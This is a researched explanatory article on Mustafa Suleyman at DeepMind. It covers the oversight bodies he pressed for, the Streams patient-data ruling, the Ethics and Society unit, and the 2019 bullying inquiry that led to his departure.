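# Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit and his 2019 exit

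## Which oversight bodies did Suleyman press for at DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people do, at a time when few people were interested in the idea. Their first major backer was the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million, according to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history based on conversations with more than 80 people. Google bought the company in January 2014. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he moved from chief executive to chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

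Suleyman came to DeepMind from charities and public policy. He led the Applied division, which put the company's research to practical use in health, energy and Google products, and in February 2016 he launched its health business, DeepMind Health. Of the founders, he argued most visibly that people outside the company should have a say in what it did. He saw no contradiction in building a technology he thought dangerous. "The goal is to mitigate the downsides," he told Metz and colleagues, and he did not think doing so required a pause.

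It is unclear how much of the push for oversight came from Suleyman alone. All three founders backed the demands made of Google in 2014, and the fullest account of the later negotiations centres on Hassabis. Of the oversight bodies, the health panel was the most clearly Suleyman's own work and left the best public record.

### The AGI safety board

Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis and his co-founders would sell DeepMind only if nobody could use its technology for military purposes and an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversaw its AGI technology. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did, but Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to these conditions. Google bought the company for $650 million.

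The second condition became the AGI safety board. Hurn (2017) recalled in the Guardian article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, three years after the sale, that the public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed and cited it as proof that the company was leading on ethics. They would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. According to *deep mind* (2018), a blog's longer copy of the same article, the Guardian asked both companies repeatedly and received one answer on the record.

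The board did meet. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, date its first meeting to 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Elon Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, calls the body a "safety council" and names some of those present, including Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page, its chair Eric Schmidt, and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman. He does not name a few others who attended, so it is unclear whether Suleyman was there. The known attendees are a poor match for the independent board in the sale terms, since two of them ran Google, which the board was supposed to check, one ran DeepMind, and Musk co-founded a competitor, OpenAI, within months.

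Isaacson gives no date for the meeting, but he places it before a conversation between Musk and President Obama in May 2015. That cannot be right if Metz and colleagues have the correct day, and their claim is more specific and probably more accurate. The February 2016 date in Quartz's October 2017 article, *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, refers to the health panel, which Quartz mentions in a correction, but is easy to mistake for the founding of the AGI safety board.

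It is also unclear when the board ended. Isaacson describes the SpaceX gathering as the "first and only meeting", and says Musk came away thinking the council was bullshit. Yet in October 2017 Suleyman still spoke of an internal ethics board as active. He told Wired UK, in remarks that Quartz relayed, that it dealt with questions about AGI, a problem he put 10 to 30 years away. Both accounts could be true if the board continued to exist without meeting, or if Google and DeepMind replaced its members. Nobody has published minutes, a decision or a list of members that would settle this.

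Suleyman seems to have been uneasy about how Google chose the members. When someone asked him in 2016 what gave the company the right to pick them without any oversight, he said he had asked Page exactly that. The source is Nature World News (2016), a weak outlet, but the remark fits with what DeepMind's leaders were privately asking for by then.

### Project Mario

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind's leaders used the change to open talks about semi-independence and outside oversight, an effort known internally as Project Mario. Most of what follows comes from Sebastian Mallaby (March 2026), "How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist", a book excerpt in the magazine Colossus that rests largely on interviews with the people involved. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, the book draws on extensive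 interviews with Hassabis and conversations with his collaborators and critics. The excerpt is therefore well informed about what the negotiators wanted, but much of the story comes from people with a stake in how the failure of the talks is seen.

The plan centered on a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Under simple majority voting, if DeepMind's and Alphabet's members disagreed, either side would have needed at least two independents to carry a decision. As far as anyone has shown, the AGI safety board had no similar arrangement. It could hear about DeepMind's work and object to it, but Google kept full ownership and therefore full control. Project Mario was an attempt to move some of that control. It would still have left open the question Suleyman says he put to Page, because the independents could decide a split vote and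 whoever chose them would have had considerable influence over the board.

DeepMind's leaders wanted a new legal form, which they called a "global interest company", to go with the board. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, lists a partial spinout and a non-profit-style structure among the options the leaders proposed. Funding was a difficulty for any of these, since a lab that depends on its parent for its whole budget is not very independent, whatever its charter says. Hoffman pledged $1 billion in support, and the promise of that much money gave the founders something to bargain with.

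For a while the plan looked close to agreement. DeepMind's leadership announced it to staff in June 2017, and by early 2018 the two sides had a term sheet, a document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the binding contract. A plan to move Suleyman to California collapsed in April 2018, and the two sides did not reach the wider settlement either. The talks continued until Alphabet ended them in April 2021, after Suleyman had left DeepMind.

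Singh writes that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead of the nine-member board. This was a clear retreat from the conditions of the 2014 sale. The founders had first asked for independent technologists and ethicists, and later for outsiders to hold a third of the seats.

### The Independent Review Panel

Neither effort had much to do with the Applied division's work at the time. The division's best-known product was Streams, a phone app for hospital staff that did not use AI. It dealt with acute kidney injury, sudden kidney damage that affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital. The condition has few or no early symptoms, and doctors find it mainly through blood tests that show a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. On a busy ward, a result can sit unread for hours. NHS England, which runs the English health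 service, already had a standard formula for spotting dangerous results, and Streams sent the resulting alerts to clinicians' phones.

DeepMind tested the app on real records. Between October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of confidential, identifiable information on 1.6 million patients. The original agreement was between the hospital and Google UK. New Scientist published a critical feature in April 2016, and other outlets followed. In November 2016, the hospital and DeepMind signed a new, tighter contract.

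The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017) lists several shortcomings, including the hospital's failure to tell patients adequately that their data would be used in a test. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the regulator asked the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep its duty of confidence in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit. It imposed no fine. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) doubts that it could have, since a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

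The ruling was against the hospital, though some coverage obscured this. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* (2017) reported that the regulator had found DeepMind's own handling of the data unlawful. DeepMind publicly accepted some of the blame. It said it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data, and had built tools for clinicians without thinking enough about patients and the public: "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

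By then Suleyman already had a panel of outsiders reviewing DeepMind Health. The company announced DeepMind Health and its Independent Review Panel together in February 2016, and the Science Media Centre dates the invitations to the panel's members to that June. The nine members included Julian Huppert, a former MP who became chair, and the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge. In a foreword to the panel's first report (2017), Suleyman wrote that he had known none of them beforehand and had wanted people who "could be angry and critical". He added that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some persuading to let them work without the usual secrecy agreements.

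The terms were generous for a company panel. Members could speak to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda, hired experts without asking DeepMind, and had a budget of £50,000, which they overspent by about £9,000 with the company's consent. They only had to publish a report every year. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same.

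The panel could investigate, publish and recommend, but it could not make DeepMind do anything. DeepMind also kept some control over its membership. Suleyman had personally appointed the first nine members, a method the panel called ad hoc, and under rules agreed by 2018, DeepMind's head of applied AI, the post Suleyman held, made the final decision on each new reviewer. The same rules introduced a fee of £6,157 a year for members, who had previously been unpaid, and required them to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

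The panel's first report came out two days after the regulator's ruling. The panel relied on a legal opinion about the patient records that it had commissioned from Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve. Data protection law separates the controller, which decides what happens to personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor. He found no evidence that it had broken its agreements with the hospital or breached confidence, so any failure in the use of records for testing was legally a matter for the Royal Free. The panel said it had no role in reviewing the hospital. This position is legally defensible, and the regulator agreed that the Royal Free was the controller, but it left the public's main complaint largely unexamined.

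Security consultants hired by the panel found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of them minor and one of medium severity. Clinical reviewers liked the technology but thought DeepMind had not always grasped how difficult it would be to introduce. The panel criticised the lack of clarity in the original data agreement and was especially worried that DeepMind had done so little to explain its links with Google to the public. After a press briefing, a Quartz reporter thought the reviewers themselves were not entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data.

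The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), set out 12 principles for judging the company, which went well beyond legal compliance to cover excessive profits, monopoly and the freedom of staff to raise concerns. It noted an outside audit by the law firm Linklaters, which found the Royal Free's use of Streams lawful, with room for improvement. It also addressed questions that the first report had put off, about how DeepMind Health meant to make money and what would stop Alphabet from changing the rules.

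The reviewers did not get a clear answer about DeepMind's business model. They could imagine a business that lost money in Britain and earned it abroad, one that existed to build Alphabet's brand or draw hospitals to Google's cloud storage, or a charitable venture. They saw no sign that DeepMind wanted to sell data or use it for advertising. But they noticed that its website promised data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", while its breast-screening research was going to run on a Google cloud service. They thought using that service was reasonable on security grounds, and asked DeepMind to explain the promise in simple language.

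The panel's larger worry was that DeepMind Health's commitments might not last. Many of them went further than the law required, so a new chief executive or an instruction from Alphabet might undo them. The panel asked whether all of them could be ended, and urged DeepMind Health to find ways to entrench its separation from its parent. Hospital contracts had led the panel to the same problem that Project Mario was meant to solve for DeepMind as a whole.

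Mallaby criticizes the panel, arguing that its incentives were distorted. He has a point, though the distortion could run in either direction. Reviewers who owe their seats and budget to the company might go easy on it. They might also be harder on it than the facts warrant to prove their independence, and the 2017 report does say that the panel would have failed if people saw it as a set of "uncritical cheerleaders". The reports do not fit either account especially well. The reviewers often praised DeepMind, but they also pressed it on exactly the points it would have preferred to leave vague. Mallaby quotes the 2018 report on the suspicion that DeepMind had a hidden agenda. In that passage, the reviewers were predicting what the public would come to think if the company stayed silent about its business model, and they wrote immediately afterwards that they did not believe it themselves.

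The privacy objections are harder for the panel to answer. Critics in the press had asked why a Google company should hold identifiable records on 1.6 million people, most of whom had never heard of the project. The panel's legal advice addressed whether DeepMind had kept to its contracts, and a patient could accept that advice and still feel that nobody had asked their permission. It took the regulator, which had legal powers and no connection with DeepMind, to establish that patients should have been told.

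In November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The review panel closed after this change. In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* (2019) relayed the news of the closure from the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's headline, preserved in Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* (2019), suggests that disagreements contributed to the decision. The reviewers had asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's promises if its owner changed its mind, and the promise to keep the reviewers was the first to be broken.

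### The Partnership on AI and Google's own groups

Suleyman also worked on oversight beyond DeepMind. He co-chaired the Partnership on AI, through which Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft promised to develop standards for the industry. The Partnership had no control over its members' products, and Quartz complained in October 2017 that it had done little since May besides retweet its own board. The complaint appeared in an article about DeepMind Ethics and Society, a research unit that DeepMind had just launched. Quartz saw no indication that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. Bloomberg has reported that Suleyman also served on review groups at Google. These were separate from the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of outsiders that Google cancelled in April 2019 after an outcry over some of its members.

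## What was DeepMind Ethics and Society, and what was Suleyman's part in it?

DeepMind launched DeepMind Ethics and Society, a research unit, on 3 October 2017, three months after the data regulator's ruling on Streams. Its staff would study AI's effects on society, fund outside researchers to do the same and hold public discussions, but the announcement did not give them a say over DeepMind's products.

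Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit together. According to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), Harding had been a special adviser to Nick Clegg, Britain's former deputy prime minister, and then a policy manager at DeepMind, where Legassick was a policy adviser. Harding had also led public policy for Google's European business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017).

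Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, said the unit had two aims, to help the people who build AI apply ethics in their daily work and to help society foresee and steer the effects of AI. Their premise was that all uses of AI should stay under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. They argued that working out what this meant in practice would take research, and one of their examples was racism in criminal justice algorithms. Science Trends explained that such bias can be unintentional. Even if a developer leaves race out of the data, the system can discriminate if other variables, such as the quality of a person's housing, correlate with race.

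The unit had six research themes. They included privacy and fairness, the economic effects of automation, the management of AI risks, morality and values, and governance and accountability, as IBTimes UK and AI Business reported. It also had five principles, which Legassick and Harding had drawn up with the Fellows, other academics and civil society groups. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) summarises them:

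- AI should serve the global social and environmental good.
- Research should be rigorous and based on evidence.
- It should be transparent and open, including about who pays for it.
- It should include a diversity of voices.
- The public's opinions should feature in all of it.

The openness principle was the most concrete. According to Science Trends, the unit promised to attach no conditions to its research grants, not to try to influence the studies it commissioned, and to disclose any money it gave its collaborators.

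The Fellows were six unpaid outside advisers. DeepMind's review of its year, *2017* (2017), names five: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate change specialist Christiana Figueres, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and James Manyika, who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute. Quartz counted nine partner institutions. Two were the AI Now Institute at New York University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics*.

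Most reports put the unit's staff at eight. Science Trends gives six, but it also seems to have mistaken members of the health panel for reviewers of the new unit, so eight is the safer figure. DeepMind planned to have about 25 staff within a year. AI Business and IBTimes UK both reported that the unit had been in preparation for 18 months or more, so preparations would have begun by about April 2016.

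### Did Suleyman create it?

Profiles of Suleyman often credit him with setting up the unit, but the evidence from the launch is less clear. Legassick and Harding signed the announcement, which did not mention him. The Verge, AI Business and SiliconANGLE did not mention him in their coverage of the launch either.

Suleyman spoke for the unit elsewhere. According to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), he told Wired that he wanted AI systems to be "our highest collective selves" and to respect human rights and equality laws. Science Trends reports that he described an effort to surround DeepMind's engineers and researchers with people who understood the consequences of their work. He also said that in a year he might look back and find mistakes in the unit, "as I did with the independent reviewers on DeepMind Health". He had personally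 appointed those reviewers, so the comparison suggests that he expected to answer for the new unit as well.

The texts are also similar in wording. Legassick and Harding wrote that technology "is not value neutral", and Suleyman made the same point almost word for word later that month. They wrote that people must fight for good outcomes, and he later wrote that a fairer world "won't emerge by accident". Both cited Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI who co-founded AI Now. The overlap shows a shared outlook but not who influenced whom, since the launch post came before his essays. As colleagues, they may also have shared drafts.

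Suleyman's interest in AI ethics goes back to when the unit was taking shape. Oxford Neuroscience's *Bellwether Lecture* (2016) advertised a June 2016 talk by him on the ethical stewardship of AI, which the organisers would not film because of its subject. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis describes Suleyman as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. This is good evidence of his motives, but that board was separate from the Ethics and Society unit.

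His own decisions are harder to establish. The launch post does not name the person to whom Harding and Legassick reported, and the launch coverage does not attribute the choice of Fellows, themes or staff to Suleyman. Both leaders came from policy work. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reports that Suleyman ran the Applied division and was also a key public face of the company who spoke to officials. The unit therefore probably grew out of his side of DeepMind, with him as its sponsor among the founders. This evidence does not show that he created the unit, and that claim also leaves out the two people who ran it.

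### Suleyman's case for responsible AI

Suleyman set out his views in a newsletter, a lecture, a speech and two essays between October 2017 and September 2018, often using the same examples. Across them he makes one argument, starting from the claim that technology is not neutral. In October 2017 he put together an issue of the newsletter Exponential View, and the website HackerNoon republished part of it as *Fair AI needs a fair society. How do we deliver?* (azeem and Suleyman, 2017). He argued there that well-meant products can still do harm, and that the people who build them need to consider their later effects. One of his examples was classroom technology that monitors students' brainwaves to measure how engaged they are.

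He then argued that the industry has the wrong incentives. Technology companies judge their success by valuations, active users and revenue, which mostly don't measure side effects, long-term consequences or social purpose. Suleyman (2018) made the same point about social media in *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman*, an essay for Wired, writing that counting likes is far simpler than understanding what it means to be liked and how that affects self-esteem. He thought these incentives drew talented people to trivial problems. He told a United Nations meeting in June 2018 that companies were creating personalised soda drinks while half a billion people had no access to clean water.

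In September 2018, The Economist published a version of that speech, *AI offers a unique opportunity for social progress*, with a milder opening to this part of the argument. At the UN, Suleyman (2018) had said that the technology industry "remains misaligned with broader society in a number of ways". The essay omits that sentence, and in it he complains only that too few of the brightest minds work on the most serious problems.

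In his Wired essay, Suleyman argued that society cannot leave important decisions to companies with the wrong incentives, and called for new ways of making decisions "that include the public directly". He admitted this would be a radical change for an industry that often preferred to settle problems unilaterally. In The Economist he asked for institutions that would guarantee ethical outcomes, and proposed rewriting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to include digital rights. He was more practical at a Bloomberg conference in Paris, covered in the Daily Herald's *Silicon Valley must consider tech ethics, DeepMind co-founder says*. He said companies should stop "tossing half-baked things over the fence" and should study how people might misuse a product before releasing it. He added that governments could help by creating sandboxes, contained areas or data sets for testing algorithms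 safely.

Suleyman probably discussed corporate accountability most fully in "The Technologist's Dilemma", the President's Lecture he gave in November 2017 at the RSA, a British social reform charity. In its summary, the RSA (2017) asks whether any model of governance has ever kept corporations aligned with the public good and held them to account. It describes his answer as "up-ending the processes by which technology is developed and deployed".

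In his essays, Suleyman describes the problem in much more detail than the solution. He writes about new incentives, mechanisms and institutions, but he does not say who should be able to overrule a company or how they would do it. This is odd, because DeepMind's leaders were negotiating with Google over exactly that question at the time, in Project Mario. DeepMind wanted a board on which outsiders could decide a split vote. The essays do not mention this proposal, though Suleyman may have been unable to discuss a confidential negotiation in public.

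Suleyman hardly acknowledges that the argument also applies to DeepMind. If commercial pressure distorts what technologists choose to build, it should also affect a company owned by Google. In the Economist essay, he mostly presents DeepMind as a good example. He cites its system for managing the cooling in Google's data centres, with energy savings of around 30%, and its work with Moorfields Eye Hospital on a system that recommended treatment for eye diseases with 94% accuracy. He led DeepMind's work in both fields.

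### Weapons and the Pentagon

In August 2017, Suleyman and Hassabis joined other founders of AI and robotics companies in signing an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, warns that such weapons would allow wars "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". The signatories felt "especially responsible" for raising this alarm because their own technology could be repurposed for these weapons. They regretted that a UN expert group had cancelled its first meeting after a few states failed to pay their contributions, and urged governments to work twice as hard at the next one.

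The letter asks governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but it does not ask for a ban. Fortune (2017) noted that the accompanying press release did call for one, and IBTimes UK attributed that demand to the letter itself. In a 2024 profile, TIME wrote that in 2018 Suleyman signed a letter endorsing a ban. TIME may have the date wrong, or it may be referring to a separate document, since DeepMind mentions having signed "public pledges", in the plural.

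Google soon put DeepMind in an awkward position by helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone imagery. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the project, and some resigned. The Daily Herald's report of the Paris conference covers both this dispute and Suleyman's remarks there. He said that DeepMind had received assurances in 2014 that its technology would never be used for weapons or surveillance, and added, "That is the position we continue to hold." In the report, he defends DeepMind's exemption but does not criticise Google's contract.

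Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* counts him among the people who resisted the Pentagon work. This fits with everything he had said about weapons, but it is unclear how he resisted. If he argued against the contract, he probably did so inside the company.

He had less patience with warnings about AI destroying humanity. In Paris he called Musk's predictions "far-fetched to say the least" and complained that they distracted people from the ordinary dangers of existing systems. His example was mapping software that is meant to help drivers avoid congestion but sends too many cars down roads that cannot handle them. DeepMind Ethics and Society took a broader view, at least in its choice of advisers, who included Bostrom, well known for his work on existential risk from AI.

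### Objections at the launch

Critics quickly pointed out that the unit had no power over the rest of DeepMind. The Verge reported that its researchers would work in parallel with product staff and have no hand in making the products. SiliconANGLE was more hopeful. It expected the unit to write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work, and thought an in-house team could help steer the company away from misusing its technology. *We want AI to benefit the world*, DeepMind's undated account of its safety and ethics work, describes the company's ethicists and policy researchers as working closely with the AI research team. This answers part of the objection, because people who talk to researchers early can influence what they do. But researchers could still ignore an ethicist's advice, and DeepMind described no procedure for resolving disagreements between them.

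The Fellows also had less power than the health panel, which could investigate DeepMind Health and publish its findings. Legassick and Harding gave the Fellows the job of offering "advice and guidance" to the unit, but did not mention any right to examine DeepMind or report on it.

According to Silicon Republic, Natasha Lomas argued in TechCrunch that DeepMind hoped to profit from AI while paying for research into its ethics, so it was hard to see how the research could be impartial. The unit's promises about unconditional grants and disclosure were a reasonable reply for outside researchers. A university team could publish an unwelcome result without losing its current grant, although it might worry about the next one. The promises gave much less protection to the unit's own staff, who worked for the company whose technology they were studying.

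Lomas also wanted DeepMind to name the members of the AGI safety board, or at least explain why it would not. The launch made the board's secrecy look worse, because DeepMind was now promoting openness as a principle of AI research while refusing to apply it to its most important ethics body. The Verge suggested that the new unit could consider how open a private AI company should be. DeepMind did not mention any attempt to do so in either of its later accounts of the unit's work.

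Some coverage treated the launch as a response to the health data affair. TechCentral.ie said it would help repair DeepMind's public image after the regulator's ruling. If preparations had begun by about April 2016, they started more than a year before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have been the reason for the unit. However, New Scientist's feature on the patient records appeared that same April, and the criticism that followed may have encouraged DeepMind to go ahead or affected when it announced the unit.

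Suleyman had expected most of this. In remarks that Science Trends quotes, he predicted that people would ask whether DeepMind was "just in-housing" its ethics. He said he respected the scepticism and shared the critics' concerns, but that DeepMind had to be "a little bit resilient" to it. He was probably sincere, and his record with the health panel gave people some reason to trust him. But he did not offer the critics any change to the unit's powers, its funding or the secrecy of the board.

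### The unit's work to mid-2019

The unit's early public work was mostly events. At Wired Live in 2017, it brought together Joy Buolamwini, who leads the Algorithmic Justice League, and experts from Human Rights Watch, the campaign group Article 36 and the British armed forces. They discussed algorithmic bias and limits on lethal autonomous weapons. The speakers were better chosen than those on the usual corporate panel, since campaigners against such weapons shared a session with people from an institution that might use them.

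According to DeepMind's undated account, the company also supported the RSA and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, in running public discussions and citizens' juries on AI ethics. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence on a question, discusses it and reaches a view. DeepMind also reports giving unrestricted grants to several universities.

The juries came closest to the direct public role in decisions that Suleyman had asked for in Wired. They let people think about AI at length and put their conclusions on record. But DeepMind does not mention any commitment to act on those conclusions, and without one a jury is closer to a careful opinion poll than to a share in the decision.

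The unit's research is harder to assess. The unit had planned to publish its first papers in early 2018, but DeepMind's account names none. It also gives no example of a product or research project that changed because of the unit's advice. The staff may still have written papers, and any influence ethicists had through conversations with engineers would not appear in a list of publications.

Suleyman was cautious about DeepMind's record on oversight. "I'm not sure that we can say it was definitely successful," he said, in remarks Silicon UK printed in its article on his later move to an investment firm. He said DeepMind had tried things including oversight boards, ethical charters and "types of research," and he still thought "radical experimentation" was essential. He also said the industry had not "come close" to giving people significant influence over AI and its role in their lives.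 It is unclear when he first made these remarks or to whom, so he may have reached this judgment only after leaving DeepMind.

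## Why did Suleyman leave DeepMind in 2019?

Suleyman lost most of his management duties after an outside lawyer investigated complaints about how he treated staff. The inquiry became public in January 2021, about 17 months after his leave was reported. In the meantime, DeepMind and Suleyman both described the leave as a rest, and reporters looked for the cause in his health projects or DeepMind's relations with Google.

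### What people said at the time

The news came out on 21 August 2019, when Turner and Bergen reported that Suleyman was on leave "after controversy over some of the projects he led". The only controversy they described at any length was over Streams and the Royal Free's patient records, and the regulator had ruled on that two years earlier. DeepMind's spokeswoman would not tell them why he was on leave, and Suleyman did not answer their emails. Their article does not mention complaints from staff.

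DeepMind disputed the phrase "placed on leave". The company said that the decision was mutual and that it expected Suleyman back by the end of the year, according to Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave 'until end of the year'* (2019). The technology journalist Tom Jowitt, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind described it as a decision between Suleyman and Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. If so, Alphabet was involved from the start.

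Suleyman responded on Twitter the next evening. He repeated what DeepMind had said and added that he was taking "some personal time for a break to recharge", according to Business Insider's *The cofounder of Google's AI company DeepMind hit back at 'speculation'* (2019). He also wrote that he looked forward to returning, BusinessLIVE's *Deepmind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set for role at Google* reported that December. He wanted to quell speculation about his absence, but Business Insider could not tell which speculation he meant.

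Most of the suggested reasons concerned Google. Sifted's *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave* (2019) asked whether the leave was a sign of a rift over how to make money from AI, since DeepMind's losses had risen 55% in a year to £470 million. Someone told the Financial Times that Suleyman had little left to manage after Google took over DeepMind's health business.

Suleyman never returned to DeepMind. On 5 December 2019 he announced that he would join Google in January to work on the "opportunities & impacts of applied AI technologies" with Kent Walker, its chief legal officer, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI. A company representative told The Verge that the job would involve AI policy, according to the opening of its report, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *DeepMind co-founder moves to Google as the AI lab positions itself*.

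DeepMind confirmed the move the same day, late in a long review of its year, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019). In it, Hassabis credited Suleyman with helping to get the company started and with projects on data centres, phone batteries and patient care. He did not mention the leave, the complaints, or Suleyman's work on ethics and oversight, for which the public knew him best. He wrote that the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice president of research, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now led much of DeepMind's work.

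A day later, Shead (2019), in *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding*, still described the true reason for the exit as unclear.

### The complaints and the inquiry

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2021 that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties after complaints that he bullied staff. Google and DeepMind confirmed part of this in a joint statement to CNBC the next day. They said they had looked into concerns about his management style "with the assistance of an external lawyer". As a result, they said, he had taken professional development training, which was continuing, and was "not managing large teams". The companies would not say what the lawyer had concluded.

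The statement is the strongest evidence available, because both companies signed it and had no obvious reason to make the story look worse than it was. It establishes that staff raised concerns, that an inquiry followed, and that the inquiry had consequences for Suleyman's job, but not what he did.

The public record on why Suleyman left DeepMind depends mainly on former employees speaking anonymously. Some told the New York Times, in an April 2024 article republished by the Deccan Herald, that he had yelled at them in the open office and berated them in long text-message threads for being bad at their jobs. Insider had reported in August 2021 that complaints about him described bullying and public humiliation, and that at least two incidents led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. One former employee told Insider that Suleyman used to say, "I crush people." The details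 of Insider's reporting come from Tech Brew's summary, *After DeepMind's cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him*.

Two payments of that size suggest that somebody took the complaints seriously, though they don't establish wrongdoing, since companies sometimes settle disputes they might have won. Confidentiality may also help explain why so few of those involved have spoken under their own names. In *Google AI Unit's High Ideals Are Tainted With Secrecy*, a 2022 Bloomberg column prompted by an unrelated harassment case at DeepMind, Olson argued that the company should drop confidentiality clauses from harassment settlements. She quoted Matt Whaley, a union official who had advised DeepMind staff and found them unusually afraid of raising concerns with management. He said the company's apparent protection of executives in the past had discouraged them.

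It is unclear when the complaints began and how many people made them. Six people told the New York Times that several employees filed formal complaints in early 2019. Suleyman has dated the episode to "sort of 2017, 2018" and spoken of "a couple of colleagues". Business Insider's *Trouble at Google's DeepMind and tech workers not going back* (2021), a newsletter promoting the Insider investigation, says the inquiry came after years of internal complaints. Both dates could be right if people complained informally for a year or two before anyone filed a formal complaint. The numbers are harder to reconcile, and "a couple" is probably too low.

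Complaints about Suleyman may have begun well before his leave. A single anonymous source told CNBC that a number of them had gone to a member of the Independent Review Panel. The panel had closed by April 2019, so if the member was still serving at the time, the complaints came at least several months before the leave. The panel was an odd place to take them, since Suleyman had chosen its first members himself. Staff may have gone there because they did not trust the usual channels, though the source did not give a reason.

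Two accounts describe what the inquiry found, which the companies did not. Olson wrote that the outside law firm had concluded that Suleyman bullied staff, and that DeepMind removed him from his management position shortly afterwards. Both DeepMind and Suleyman declined to comment to her. Mallaby's more detailed 2026 account describes a three-month inquiry that ended in a report of about 25 pages, which found misconduct. The report is not public, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyer weighed the evidence or which allegations the finding covered. "Misconduct" could mean anything from a few outbursts to a long campaign against particular people.

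According to Mallaby, Google thought the behaviour fell in a grey zone. That would explain why Suleyman lost his staff but gained a vice presidency. The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the conversations, reported that multiple people told Hassabis the punishment should go further.

How Suleyman learned of the consequences is in dispute. He recalls a private conversation in which he understood that he faced a choice. DeepMind's description of the leave as "mutual" was fair if he really chose to step away, but technically defensible and misleading if he was picking between unwelcome options after an adverse report. Either way, the reference to "ten hectic years" left out the inquiry. Employers have good reasons to keep personnel matters confidential, and DeepMind later cited them, but it could have declined to give a reason for the leave.

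### Suleyman's response

Suleyman has not publicly contested the core of the complaints. In January 2021 he told the Wall Street Journal that he had "accepted feedback" that he drove people too hard and that his management style was sometimes not constructive. He apologised "unequivocally" to those affected.

He said more a year later in a podcast interview with Reid Hoffman, transcribed in Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*. "I really screwed up," he said, explaining that he had been "very demanding, and pretty relentless", with unreasonable expectations of what people should deliver and when, and that this had created "a very rough environment for some people". He had been working with a coach for several years, and the coach had recently interviewed some of his former DeepMind staff to collect their criticisms.

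The setting was friendly. Hoffman had known Suleyman for more than ten years, had backed Project Mario, and was welcoming him to Greylock, the venture capital firm where Hoffman was a partner. Hoffman raised the subject himself but did not ask about the inquiry's findings or the settlements. Suleyman's apology was also narrower than the allegations. He admitted to setting impossible deadlines and paying too little attention to how people felt, but did not say whether he had shouted at people or humiliated them in front of colleagues, as former employees say he did.

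He gave his cautious verdict on DeepMind's experiments with oversight in the same interview, two years after leaving DeepMind and as he was leaving Google.

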